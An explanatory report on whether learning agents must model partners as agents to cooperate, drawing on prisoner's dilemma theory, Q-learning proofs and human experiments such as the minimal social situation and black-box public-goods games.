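# Do learning agents need a world model that separates agents from non-agents in order to cooperate?

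## What the question asks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. When several agents share an environment, each one's reward depends partly on what the others do, and often all of them would do better if they cooperated. Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of such groups. A younger field, cooperative AI, deals with how they can secure the gains from cooperation.

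A learning agent can treat another agent as part of its surroundings, no different in kind from a wall or the weather, or it can represent the other agent as something that chooses, learns and has goals. The question is whether agents need the second kind of representation to cooperate well.

Malenfant and Richards, in their work on "hidden gifts", give the example of a neighbour who leaves the parking spot in front of your house free while you are out. You benefit, but you may never learn that the neighbour chose to do this. A learning agent in your position has a harder time, because it cannot easily credit a good outcome to an action it never saw. The example shows that an agent can benefit from a choice it doesn't know about, but not whether dependable cooperation can develop this way. That would require evidence that cooperation lasts, as well as evidence that it can arise.

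In this report, a partner is the other agent in an interaction, whether friendly or hostile. Much of the literature uses "opponent" for both. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. A world model, which may be learned or given, predicts what the agent will observe next if it takes a certain action. A separating model is a world model that represents other agents differently from objects, for instance by assigning them their own goals, policies or learning processes.

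### One game, played once and played often

Much of the evidence comes from a small game, the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment to cooperate or to defect. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, use these payoffs, with the agent's own payoff first in each cell:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
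|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Agent defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the players meet once. If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 2 and cooperating earns 1. If the partner defects, defecting earns 0 and cooperating earns −1. Defecting is better by one point either way, so two self-interested players both defect and get 0, although each could have had 1. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. A social dilemma is a situation like this, in which each player does better by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* found in its experiments that recent language models consistently defected in one-shot dilemmas, much as the theory predicts, with their reasoning mode on or off.

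Repeating the game can make cooperation the better choice, because an agent's move now can affect what its partner does later. A tit-for-tat partner, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. Over a hundred rounds with this partner, an agent that always cooperates earns 100, while one that always defects earns 2 in the first round and nothing after that. An agent that defects once and then returns to cooperating earns 2 and then −1, for a total of 1, whereas cooperating in both rounds would have earned 2. If each round has a probability *p* of being followed by another, constant defection still earns 2 in total, while constant cooperation earns 1/(1 − *p*) on average, which is greater than 2 when *p* exceeds one half.

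The hundred-round version of the prisoner's dilemma dates from the game's invention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the inventors, Flood and Dresher, persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in early 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences.

But a known last round can undermine cooperation. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in the final round, so nobody has one in the round before it, and so on back to the start. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda for the field, adds that the players must know the length, know that the other knows it, and so on for at least as many levels as there are rounds. With fewer levels, the reasoning doesn't reach the first round. Weis and colleagues also fix the length at 100 rounds, which they consider enough for their small networks to behave roughly as if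 the game had no end.

None of this makes cooperation likely. Constant defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, since an agent whose partner never cooperates cannot get a payoff above 0. Agents that learn independently often end up at this equilibrium.

In a common-interest task, by contrast, neither agent can gain by letting the other down. For example, two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each scores 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. They only have to settle on a side. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls the fully cooperative setting "a particularly easy case" that avoids much harder problems. Success there shows that agents can coordinate, but not what they would do if they could gain by letting each other down.

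### Learning from reward and learning a model

A reward-driven rule changes behaviour from past rewards alone, without predicting the world. (The machine-learning term is "model-free".) The standard example is Q-learning. For each situation *s* and action *a* the agent stores a number, Q(*s*, *a*), its estimate of the total reward that will follow. After acting, it receives a reward *r*, finds itself in a new situation *s′*, and corrects the estimate:

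Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α [ *r* + γ max Q(*s′*, *b*) − Q(*s*, *a*) ]

Here α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, γ sets how much later rewards count, and the maximum is taken over the actions *b* open to the agent next. If γ is 0, α is 0.1 and all estimates start at 0, one round of cooperating against a defector moves the estimate for cooperation to −0.1, and one round of defecting against a cooperator moves the estimate for defection to 0.2. The agent now favours defection. It stores only two numbers, which estimate how much reward each action has brought, and does not predict what its partner will do.

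A model-based learner estimates what each action will lead to and what reward it will bring, so it can compare its options before it acts. In the repeated game, a reward-driven agent may store a high value for "cooperate after mutual cooperation". A model-based agent can make the same choice by predicting that its partner will cooperate again.

Standard methods of both kinds assume that the environment is stationary, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same chance of producing each outcome. A partner with a fixed policy satisfies this assumption. So does a partner that plays tit-for-tat, provided that the agent can observe the previous round, because the rule of copying the agent's last move never changes. A partner that learns violates the assumption because its policy changes over time.

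Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, illustrate the problem with a partner that at first cooperates at random a quarter of the time. On the payoffs above, defecting against it earns 0.5 a round on average and cooperating loses 0.5, so the agent learns to defect. Then the partner switches to tit-for-tat, and defecting earns 0 a round where cooperation would earn 1. When both sides learn, each adjustment by one can change which policy is best for the other, and the proofs that Q-learning finds the best policy no longer apply.

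If the partner cooperates with probability *q* whatever the agent does, cooperating earns 2*q* − 1 on average and defecting earns 2*q*, so defecting is always better by one point. An agent that treats *q* as independent of its own behaviour will therefore defect, and it will keep defecting even as the partner learns from this and *q* falls to its lowest level. To escape this outcome, the agent's behaviour has to be sensitive in some way to the fact that *q* depends on what it does. The dispute is over what that sensitivity requires.

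### Five grades of representation

An agent can take account of its partner to at least five distinct degrees, and "modelling the partner" can refer to several of them.

1. The agent reacts to reward only. Win–stay, lose–shift, also called Pavlov, repeats the last choice after a good payoff (1 or 2) and switches after a bad one (0 or −1). An agent can follow this rule without ever finding out that there is a second player.
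2. The agent conditions on the partner's last move as it would on any other observation. Tit-for-tat needs a table with two rows. It would run unchanged if the signal came from a coloured lamp.
3. The agent predicts all its observations with one undivided model. In one of the designs of Weis and colleagues, a single network learns to predict the next item in the stream of actions, observations and rewards. Before each move the agent runs the network fifteen rounds ahead and shifts its choice towards the action with the better predicted return. The partner's moves appear in that stream, and nothing in the design marks them off from the rest.
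4. The agent has a distinct component for the partner. Fictitious play, a method from 1951, counts the partner's past moves and takes the frequencies as the partner's strategy. After 30 cooperative moves in 40 rounds, the agent expects cooperation with probability 0.75 and plays its best reply to that.
5. The agent represents the partner's goals, beliefs or learning. After a defection, it can weigh whether the partner was retaliating, made a slip or means to exploit it, and it can answer each case differently. Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, studies cooperation built on inferences of this sort. An agent may also represent how its partner learns. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, part of a teaching curriculum, describes this as finding the best response to the partner's learning algorithm instead of to its current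 policy.

Explicit separation begins only at grade 4. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines a model of another agent as a function that takes in some of the interaction history and returns a prediction about that agent, such as its next action, type or goals. To build one, a designer must first decide which part of the world is an agent. At grades 1 to 3, no one has made that decision. A grade 3 network might still learn to encode partners differently from objects, but that separation would be implicit. Researchers would have to look for it inside the trained network, and they would need a definition of "agent" to do so.

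Papers do not use the labels consistently. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses "implicit modelling" for methods in which a central evaluator sees every agent's states and actions during training, and the agents later act without it. Those agents have no explicit mechanism for adapting to a partner whose policy they did not encounter in training. Methods that instead predict the partner's behaviour face a difficult learning problem, because both the history they start from and the policy they try to recover are large and complicated.

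Labels supplied from outside can also separate agents from non-agents. In one exercise in the Foundation's curriculum, students consider what goes wrong if a learner always receives these labels in training. A likely answer is that the learner gets no practice in identifying agents itself, and will be unable to do so when labels are missing.

A higher grade does not guarantee more cooperation. Fictitious play has a separate component for the partner, but it still defects in every round of the prisoner's dilemma because defection is the best reply to any fixed frequency of cooperation. In the example, defecting earns 1.5 and cooperating earns 0.5. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues rank algorithms by how they cope with a changing partner, and they put fictitious play in their lowest category, "ignore", because it treats the partner's frequency of cooperation as fixed. Two tit-for-tat players are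 far simpler, yet they cooperate in every round.

### What it means to cooperate well

The simplest measure is joint payoff. In the game above, the players together earn 2 points in a round if both cooperate, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* defines the field's aim as high joint welfare in social dilemmas, which agents should achieve across a wide range of settings.

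However, a high score in one match can be fragile. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other copies the defection in the next round, and the first copies it in the round after that. Each player then alternates between −1 and 2 indefinitely, averaging 0.5 per round instead of 1. Two Pavlov players recover from the same mistake. The player who defected earned 2 and keeps defecting, while the other earned −1 and switches to defection. Both then earn 0, so both switch back to cooperation. A second requirement is therefore stability, meaning that cooperation survives errors and further learning.

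Pavlov does badly on a third criterion, resistance to exploitation. Any player can guarantee itself at least 0 by defecting. Against a partner that always defects, Pavlov alternates between cooperating and defecting and averages −0.5, while the partner averages 1. Tit-for-tat loses only one point to the same partner, in the first round. This weakness also matters in practice. The Cooperative AI Foundation expects most people and companies to prefer an assistant that protects their interests, so an exploitable agent may never be deployed and have the chance to cooperate.

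The last criterion is success with unfamiliar partners, which scores with training partners cannot measure. Two drivers who learned together to keep left always pass each other safely but will crash into anyone who learned to keep right.

Researchers have proposed formal versions of some of these criteria. Powers and Shoham (2004), as summarised by Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, set three requirements for a learner. It must come close to the best response against its actual partner. When it plays with copies of itself, it must nearly match the payoff of an equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for everyone. It must also never fall much below the payoff it could guarantee itself whatever its partner does. In the repeated game above, the payoffs in the second and third requirements are about 1 and about 0 a round. But the Foundation regards the definition of a cooperative agent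 as unsettled, and a result that satisfies one criterion may be little evidence about the others.

### Three answers

The first position is that agents at grades 1 and 2 can reach and maintain cooperation through reward-driven rules alone, with no model of the partner or anything else.

The second is that an agent must model its partner as an agent, at grade 4 or 5. Albrecht and Stone call such modelling a key requirement for effective collaboration when there are no agreed protocols for coordination or communication, though they acknowledge that some algorithms learn to coordinate without it.

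Weis and colleagues defend the third view, that a single predictive model of everything the agent observes is enough at grade 3 if the agent trains with sufficiently varied partners.

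## The case for simple rules: people who do not know they have a partner

The oldest support for the first position, that reward-driven rules are enough, comes from experiments on people. In 1956 the psychologists Sidowski, Wyckoff and Tabory tried to explain social behaviour by reward and punishment alone, without appealing to awareness or understanding. They paired college students so that each could help or hurt the other, but neither knew the other existed. They called this arrangement the minimal social situation.

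### Two rooms, two buttons

*Learning to cooperate without awareness in multiplayer minimal social situations* (Colman, Pulford and colleagues, 2010) describes the original set-up. The two participants sat in separate rooms, each with two buttons, a points counter and electrodes on one hand. One button gave points to the person in the other room, and the other gave that person a painful shock. The rewarding button was on the left for half of the participants and on the right for the other half, so a preference for one side could not be mistaken for cooperation. Each participant tried to collect points and avoid shocks.

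If pressing the rewarding button counts as cooperating and pressing the other as defecting, the payoffs are as follows, with the participant's own payoff first in each cell:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant cooperates** | +, + | −, + |
| **Participant defects** | +, − | −, − |

The prisoner's dilemma gives the same table if we replace the payoffs 1 and 2 with a plus, and 0 and −1 with a minus.

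Colman and colleagues also give a more everyday version. Two parents pack snacks for their children, not knowing that the children share their food at school. Each child is allergic to one of the snacks the other child's parent might pack. Each parent's choice determines whether the other parent's child falls ill, but doesn't affect their own child's health.

In the first experiment, pairs who received strong shocks gave each other points on about 65% of presses by the end of the session, while pairs who received weak shocks did not improve. These figures come from Siegel's 1976 thesis, *Development of Cooperation Between Children in the Minimal Social Situation*, which reviews the early studies. Most later experimenters dropped the shocks and used gains and losses of points. According to Colman and colleagues, a typical finding was about 75% cooperative choices after 200 rounds, compared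 with 50% for random pressing. A few pairs ended up cooperating in every round. When the experimenters interviewed participants afterwards, none had guessed that another person was involved.

Sidowski (1957) told some participants that someone in another room controlled their points and shocks, and that they controlled that person's. These pairs cooperated no more than the rest. Kelley and colleagues (1962) found that informed pairs did cooperate more. Colman and colleagues call the increase small, while Siegel describes it as a clear improvement, with significantly more of the informed pairs settling into cooperation. Kelley's team had introduced the participants to each other and drawn them a diagram of how the buttons worked, leaving out only which button did what. In Smith and Murdoch's (1970) study, eight of nine informed pairs reached steady cooperation, compared with three of seven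 uninformed pairs. People can therefore learn to cooperate in this task without knowing they have a partner, but a good explanation of how the two are connected probably helps.

### Why win–stay, lose–shift works here

In 1959 Thibaut and Kelley proposed that the participants follow win–stay, lose–shift. For a choice between two options, this is about the simplest form of the law of effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike stated in 1911. Under that law, a response becomes more likely to recur in the same situation if it brings satisfaction and less likely if it brings discomfort.

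Suppose both participants follow the rule exactly. There are four possible first rounds (C stands for cooperate and D for defect):

| Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| C, C | C, C | C, C |
| D, D | C, C | C, C |
| C, D | D, D | C, C |
| D, C | D, D | C, C |

If both cooperate, both receive a reward and neither changes. If both defect, both receive a punishment, so both switch to cooperating and stay there. In the last two rows, the lone cooperator switches to defection, so both defect and are punished, and then both switch to cooperation. Two Pavlov players recover from a mistake in the prisoner's dilemma in the same way. Every start leads to mutual cooperation by the third round.

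The rule works only if the participants move at the same time, a detail neither of them knows about. Suppose instead that they take turns, and that A cooperates and B then defects. B's defection punishes A, who switches to defection. This punishes B, who switches to cooperation. A is now rewarded and defects again, so B switches back to defection. A then switches back to cooperation, which rewards B, who keeps defecting. The pair repeats the sequence cooperate, defect, defect indefinitely. According to Siegel, Kelley and colleagues found that uninformed pairs did better when they moved simultaneously.

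### Larger groups

Coleman, Colman and Thomas (1990) extended the analysis to larger groups. In their model, the players sit in a ring, and each player's choice rewards or punishes the next player. Everyone follows win–stay, lose–shift, so a player switches exactly when the previous player has defected.

If cooperation is 0 and defection is 1, a player's next choice is their own last choice plus that of the player before them, with 1 + 1 counted as 0. Applying this rule twice gives the choice two rounds later, which is the player's own choice, plus twice the choice of the player one place back, plus the choice of the player two places back. The middle term is always 0. In a pair, the player two places back is the player themselves, so the sum is twice their own choice, which is 0, and both players cooperate in round three. By the same reasoning, a player's choice four rounds after the first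 is their own first choice plus that of the player four places back, so a group of four cooperates by round five. The pattern continues for groups of 8, 16 and every further power of 2.

A group of three fails. Player 1's choice affects Player 2, Player 2's affects Player 3, and Player 3's affects Player 1. If only Player 1 defects at first, the rounds go like this:

D, C, C → D, D, C → D, C, D → C, D, D → D, D, C → …

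Three players reach full cooperation only if they all make the same choice in the first round, which has a probability of 1/4. After any other start, two of the three defect in every round from the second on. They could reach full cooperation only from a round in which all three defected, and that cannot happen because the number of defectors is always even after the first round. In a group of five, the probability of cooperation is 1/16. In a group of six, 4 of the 64 possible starts lead to cooperation.

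Colman and colleagues tested these predictions on networked computers. In their first experiment, 85 students pressed one of two keys 200 times and received 5 pence or nothing after each press. They did not know that their payments depended on anyone else. Random delays of a few seconds hid the fact that the computer was waiting for other people, which participants in earlier studies might have noticed. The percentages of cooperative choices were:

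| Group size | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 51–100 | Rounds 101–150 | Rounds 151–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57 | 59 | 65 | 67 |
| 3 | 50 | 53 | 49 | 51 |
| 4 | 50 | 53 | 51 | 50 |
| 6 | 55 | 56 | 58 | 56 |

Only the pairs learned to cooperate, and only slowly. With ten pairs, the rise in cooperation narrowly missed significance in an ordinary analysis of variance (p = 0.09), but a time-series analysis, which is better at detecting gradual trends, detected it. The groups of four should have been cooperating by the fifth round but were still at chance after 200 rounds.

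The other three experiments were designed to make the task easier. In the second, the experimenters told 45 new participants that the computers were networked and that others in the group might affect their payments. Pairs did slightly worse than the uninformed pairs had, and larger groups again failed to learn. Colman and colleagues suggest that the information gave people more false theories to try.

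The third experiment had 50 rounds and paid ten times as much per round. Group members could talk for up to a minute after every ten rounds, and after round 30 they also learned that they affected one another's payoffs. Pairs reached 80% cooperation in the last ten rounds. Groups of three rose from 43% to 76%, because two of the five groups apparently worked out the problem and then cooperated perfectly. Groups of four stayed near 50%. In the fourth experiment, groups of three and four knew that others were involved, and gained £1 or lost 50 pence in each round. They showed no clear trend either.

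Colman and colleagues attribute the group-size effect to errors. In their simulations, players at first depart from the rule after 20% of rewards and 50% of punishments, and these error rates halve every 200 rounds. Cooperation rises from 54% to 67% in simulated pairs, close to the real pairs, but stays at about 50% in simulated groups of four. At the initial error rates, a pair with one defector has about a 10% chance of returning to cooperation without a mistake, compared with about 0.04% for a group of four.

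A 50% error rate after punishment is chance level, so the simulated players start out with no tendency to switch after a loss. The real players were similar, failing to switch after 45 to 56% of unrewarded rounds. Sidowski and Kelley had already found that people repeat rewarded choices without reliably abandoning punished ones. Siegel found something similar in 19 pairs of young schoolchildren. Ten pairs learned to cooperate without help, yet the children followed win–stay, lose–shift only about half the time and did not improve much at it. When she explained the rule to five other pairs, four cooperated immediately. The rule therefore works for people who follow it, but most of the pairs who learned unaided seem to have done so without following it strictly.

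### When cooperation has a cost

The minimal social situation lacks the temptation to defect, which is the main obstacle to cooperation in a full social dilemma such as the prisoner's dilemma. A participant receives the same payoff from either button, whatever the partner does, so all four outcomes are Nash equilibria. The button experiments therefore cannot show whether uninformed people would resist a temptation to defect.

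Other experiments do include the temptation to defect. *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models* (Erev and Roth, 2007) discusses a classic study by Rapoport and Chammah, in which pairs played a prisoner's dilemma 300 times. Each player gained 1 if both cooperated and lost 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player gained 10 and the other lost 10. Cooperation rose from about 30% in the second block of 50 rounds to above 50% in the last. Simple learning models wrongly predict that cooperation will fall, because they rate each action by the payoffs it has brought and don't account for its effect on the partner's later choices.

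Danieli (2000) repeated the experiment and added a second version, in which participants in groups of four drew a new partner at random after each round. Cooperation in the last 50 rounds was 65% with a fixed partner and 15% with changing partners. The models describe people's behavior much better in the second version, where people mostly defect and a choice has little influence on how the next partner behaves.

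This is a problem for the claim that any reward-driven rule is enough, but less of one for the first position as a whole, because Erev and Roth criticise models that keep one running value per action. Tit-for-tat and win–stay, lose–shift keep no such values, and both can sustain cooperation without representing the partner's goals. The failure of the simplest models shows that people's behaviour is sensitive to the future effects of their choices, but not whether this comes from thinking about the partner.

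Simpler rules also produced more cooperation in an experiment where players were tempted to compete. Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea (2017), in *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation*, had pairs choose a level of competition between 0.1 and 6 every eight seconds for 600 rounds. If both chose the minimum, each earned 3.45 cents a round. If both chose 3, the equilibrium of the one-round game, each earned 2 cents. Every participant saw both players' last choices and payoffs, but not the payoff formula. Half of the pairs also saw a curve of what they would have earned from every other choice.

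In the last 300 rounds, pairs without the curve averaged 1.23, well on the cooperative side of the equilibrium, while pairs with it averaged 2.62. Median earnings over those rounds were €9.56 without the curve and €6.01 with it. People who could see the curve tended to move towards the best reply to their partner's last choice, and so ended up near the equilibrium. The others came to rely on cruder habits, continuing any adjustment that had raised their payoff, reversing any that had lowered it, and copying their partner's moves.

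Unlike Sidowski's students, these people knew they had a partner and could see what the partner did. Copying a visible move belongs to the second of the five grades of representation, not the first. Still, the result counts against the idea that better reasoning about one's own payoffs will always produce more cooperation.

### Learning that looks like reciprocity

Reward-driven learning can produce some of the same cooperative behaviour as people who think about one another's motives, so human cooperation is weaker evidence than it may seem that partners need to understand each other. The best-known case is the public-goods game, a social dilemma for groups. In a group of three, for example, each member has 20 coins and decides how many to put into a common pot. Every coin in the pot pays 0.4 coins to each member, so contributing a coin costs the giver 0.6 and earns the group 1.2 in total.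 If all contribute everything, each ends up with 24 coins instead of 20, but any one member would earn more by keeping their own coins while the others contribute.

When people play this game repeatedly, contributions usually start fairly high and then fall. *The stability of conditional cooperation* (2020) describes two common explanations. One is that people are conditional cooperators who withdraw when others don't contribute enough, and the other is that they start out confused and gradually learn which choice earns them more. The usual experiment cannot separate these explanations, because after every round participants see both what the others did and what they themselves earned.

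*The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2022) describes a way around the difficulty. Experimenters tell participants that they are putting coins into a "black box" that gives uncertain returns, when they are actually playing a public-goods game with one another, much as Sidowski's students were exchanging shocks and points. In the original black-box study, contributions fell from about 40–50% at the start to about 15% by round 16. They followed almost the same curve in the ordinary game, where people could observe their groupmates' decisions.

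The 2022 experiment tested whether the hidden players were affecting one another's learning. A computer program that contributed at random replaced each participant's groupmates, and the rate of decline did not change significantly. The experiment also showed that slow learning can resemble steady cooperation. When each coin returned 0.8 to the contributor, or when the group had twelve members, people still contributed about half their coins after 16 rounds. After 40 rounds, they contributed only 6.2 and 5.4 of their 20 coins, respectively. Someone who saw only the first 16 rounds might have concluded that they had a lasting wish to help.

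Burton-Chellew and West's *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, an analysis of 237 published games, found the same pattern in ordinary experiments. Contributions fell more slowly where it was harder for people to connect their own contribution with their payoff. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) showed people the two kinds of information separately and also concluded that learning played the larger role.

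Burton-Chellew and West acknowledge that matching averages do not prove that the same process is at work in both games. People did respond somewhat to their groupmates' choices when they could see those choices but not their groupmates' payoffs. The claim that players are confused is also disputed. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (2024), only 2.8% of participants reported that they had not fully understood the task, and their contributions were not random. This is weak evidence against confusion, since people can misunderstand a game confidently and consistently, but it suggests that first-round contributions are more than noise.

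Patterns in individual choices also fit both readings. Conditional cooperators contribute more after others have contributed more. The choices of "moody" conditional cooperators also depend on their own last move. Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, used simulations to argue that reward-driven learning could generate both patterns. If a player cooperates and many others do too, the payoff is high and the player becomes more likely to cooperate again, which looks like returning a favour.

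Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*. People in groups of four played 20 rounds each of a prisoner's dilemma and a public-goods game. Two reward-driven models fitted their choices better than plain conditional cooperation did, and about as well as moody conditional cooperation. One of the models fitted best when it treated even the lowest payoff as satisfactory, so every outcome strengthened the last choice, though by different amounts, and losses again did not cause switching.

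This evidence supports the first position less than it may seem to. Cooperation fell over time in the black-box games and in both of Horita's games. When cooperating had a cost, people mostly learned from their payoffs to stop.

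## The case for simple rules: learning algorithms

Reward-driven algorithms allow a cleaner test than experiments on people, because the programmer decides exactly what the algorithm observes and remembers. Some of these algorithms learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and in a few cases mathematicians have proved when this happens.

### Win–stay, lose–shift with a temptation to defect

On the payoffs used so far, win–stay, lose–shift (Pavlov) responds to each possible round as follows:

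| Pavlov's move | Partner's move | Pavlov's payoff | Pavlov's next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 1 | Cooperate |
| Cooperate | Defect | −1 | Defect |
| Defect | Cooperate | 2 | Defect |
| Defect | Defect | 0 | Cooperate |

Pavlov cooperates after a round in which both players made the same choice, and defects after any other. This gets two Pavlov players out of mutual defection. But if Pavlov defects by mistake against a partner that always cooperates, it earns 2 and keeps defecting.

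A constant defector averages 1 a round against Pavlov, the same as it would earn from mutual cooperation, so Pavlov barely discourages defection with these payoffs. A player who defects once against a Pavlov partner and then returns to Pavlov earns 2 instead of 1 in that round and 0 instead of 1 in the next, when both defect. Cooperation then resumes. The gain and the loss are equal, but the gain comes first, so a player who gives later rewards even slightly less weight does better by defecting.

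Other payoffs change this. Write T for the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection. The player gains T − R now and loses R − P a round later, so defection doesn't pay if

γ > (T − R) / (R − P)

where γ, the discount factor, is the weight on a reward one round away. On the payoffs above the right-hand side is 1, and γ is always below 1.

### How Q-learners get from defection to Pavlov

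A programmer can simply write Pavlov into an agent. It is a different matter whether an agent that starts by defecting will learn it. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that Q-learners can, under certain conditions. (They call it collusion because they are concerned with pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high.)

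Their learner remembers the last round. It stores eight values, one for each combination of the four possible last rounds and the two actions. After each move it updates one of these values with the Q-learning formula given earlier, in which α is the learning rate. The learner can see its partner's last move, which puts it at the second of the five grades of representation. It needs that memory to cooperate. According to Bertrand and colleagues, earlier work on Q-learners without memory found no equilibrium of the learning process in which cooperation had the higher value.

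In their main example, mutual cooperation pays each player 3.6 and mutual defection pays 2. If only one player defects, the defector earns 3.8 and the cooperator 1.8. The dilemma is mild because cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 0.2 and raises the partner's by 1.8, compared with 1 and 2 under the earlier payoffs. The threshold for γ is 0.125, and they set γ to 0.6.

The proof depends on the values the learner starts with. Three totals, each counting later rewards at the discount γ, serve as yardsticks:

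- Permanent mutual defection is worth P/(1 − γ), which is 5.
- Alternating between mutual defection and mutual cooperation, with defection first, is worth (P + γR)/(1 − γ²), which is 6.5.
- Permanent mutual cooperation is worth R/(1 − γ), which is 9.

The learner must start as a constant defector, with defection valued above cooperation in all four situations, and the previous round must count as mutual defection. The values must also satisfy the following conditions, and the last column gives a set that does.

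| Stored value | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate after mutual defection | Between 5 and 6.5 | 6 |
| Defect after mutual defection | Below the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation | 7 |
| Cooperate after mutual cooperation | Between 6.5 and 9 | 8 |
| Defect after mutual cooperation | No further condition | 9 |

These starting values are optimistic in that defection can't yield as much as the learner expects. The following example uses an α of 0.1 and no random exploration.

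1. Both players defect for 17 rounds. Each round pays only 2, so the value of defecting after mutual defection sinks from 7 towards 5. After round 17 it is just below 6, the untested value of cooperating.
2. Both players now cooperate after mutual defection but still defect after mutual cooperation. Bertrand and colleagues call this policy "lose–shift". The players alternate between the two outcomes for eight rounds, while the value of defecting after mutual cooperation sinks from 9 towards 6.5. After round 25 it is below 8, the value of cooperating there.
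3. From round 26 both players cooperate in every round. The value of cooperating after mutual cooperation climbs towards 9, and nothing pushes them out again. After a one-sided defection they would still defect, so the policy is Pavlov.

Each condition keeps one of these steps from failing. If the value of cooperating after mutual defection starts below 5, the value of defecting never falls below it, and the players defect forever. If the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation starts below 6.5, the players get stuck alternating and average 2.8 a round. If it starts above 9, mutual cooperation yields less than expected, so its value falls when the players try it. In the simulations that Bertrand and colleagues show, breaking any one of the conditions kept the players from reaching Pavlov.

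A programmer can set the starting values of a table by hand, but not those of a neural network. Bertrand and colleagues suggest first training the network against a random partner. The network learns to defect, but its values stay above the return from permanent mutual defection because a random partner cooperates half the time. They tried this with a small network, which then played against itself while its exploration rate fell from 50% to 1%. It switched from always defecting to playing Pavlov after about 6,000 training steps.

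### One table for two players

Both players in this proof use the first player's table of values. The second player looks up its move with the two roles swapped, and only the first player's experience updates the table. The second player is therefore always a copy of the first, and any change in one player's policy immediately changes the other's.

This removes most of the usual obstacle to cooperation, because the shared table ties the partner's behaviour to the learner's own. Without exploration, and starting from mutual defection, the players always make the same move, so they only ever experience mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The payoffs for one-sided defection, 3.8 and 1.8, never enter the updates. With suitable starting values, the players would go through the same three phases on the earlier payoffs, even though Pavlov is not an equilibrium there, because neither would ever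 experience the payoff of 2 for defecting against a cooperator. Bertrand and colleagues exclude that case by requiring γ to exceed the threshold. Above the threshold, Pavlov is an equilibrium even between independent players, so the copies at least learn a policy that neither would have a reason to abandon.

Exploration reintroduces the temptation. In Bertrand and colleagues' second theorem, each player chooses the lower-valued action with a small probability ε. If ε and α are small enough, these moves are too rare, and each changes the values too little, to disrupt the sequence. This theorem guarantees less than the first. With high probability the players reach either Pavlov or lose–shift, and under lose–shift they cooperate only every other round. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that they keep the policy they reach. In simulations of 2,000 rounds, cooperation was more frequent when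 ε and α were smaller, and there was none at an exploration rate of 20%.

Bertrand and colleagues say the main limitation of their analysis is that the proofs currently depend on the shared table. They point to simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn in which Q-learners without a shared table still cooperated most of the time, though they kept switching between strategies.

Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran a much larger set of simulations in which each player learned its own table. The players again remembered one round. Schaefer tried 150,000 combinations of payoffs, discount factor, learning rate and exploration rate, with 100 games of a million rounds for each. A pair counted as cooperative if its final policies led out of mutual defection and never left either player exploited more than half the time.

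Many pairs passed this test, mainly by always cooperating, playing Pavlov, or alternating between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The test is generous, because the alternating pairs defect half the time and a player that always cooperates has no defence against a defector.

Whether cooperation emerged depended heavily on the game. A grim-trigger player cooperates until the partner first defects, then defects forever. If the partner plays either grim trigger or constant defection, these two strategies have the same expected payoff for the agent at a certain probability that the partner plays grim trigger. With the earlier payoffs, this break-even probability is (1 − γ)/γ, which is one third when γ is 0.75 and one ninth when γ is 0.9. The lower it is, the safer it is to try cooperating.

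Schaefer's measure accounts for how strongly the game pulls players to either side of the break-even point, and it predicts a boundary between games where Q-learners cooperate and games where they defect. The boundary also depends on how the agents learn. With the earlier payoffs, γ at 0.75 and a learning rate of 0.01, Schaefer estimates that a pair exploring on 1% of moves falls on the cooperative side and a pair exploring on 10% falls on the defecting side. This prediction is rough because the boundary is blurred for games like this one, where cooperation is only moderately attractive. Learners whose starting values were set to the value of permanent cooperation cooperated more than learners that started at zero, although the boundary stayed in about the same place.

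Schaefer then compared the algorithms with people, using laboratory experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette had collected. These covered 24 combinations of payoffs and discount factor. For each combination, Schaefer measured the share of participants who cooperated in the first round of their seventh game and the share of cooperative pairs among Q-learners under similar conditions. The correlation between the two shares was above 0.8.

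People and Q-learners tend to cooperate in the same games, but they may arrive at cooperation in different ways. The participants had played six games, while the algorithms had played a million rounds. A person who thought about what the partner might do and worked out the break-even probability in advance would also cooperate more where that probability is low. We would therefore expect the same correlation whether people learned from reward alone or reasoned about their partners.

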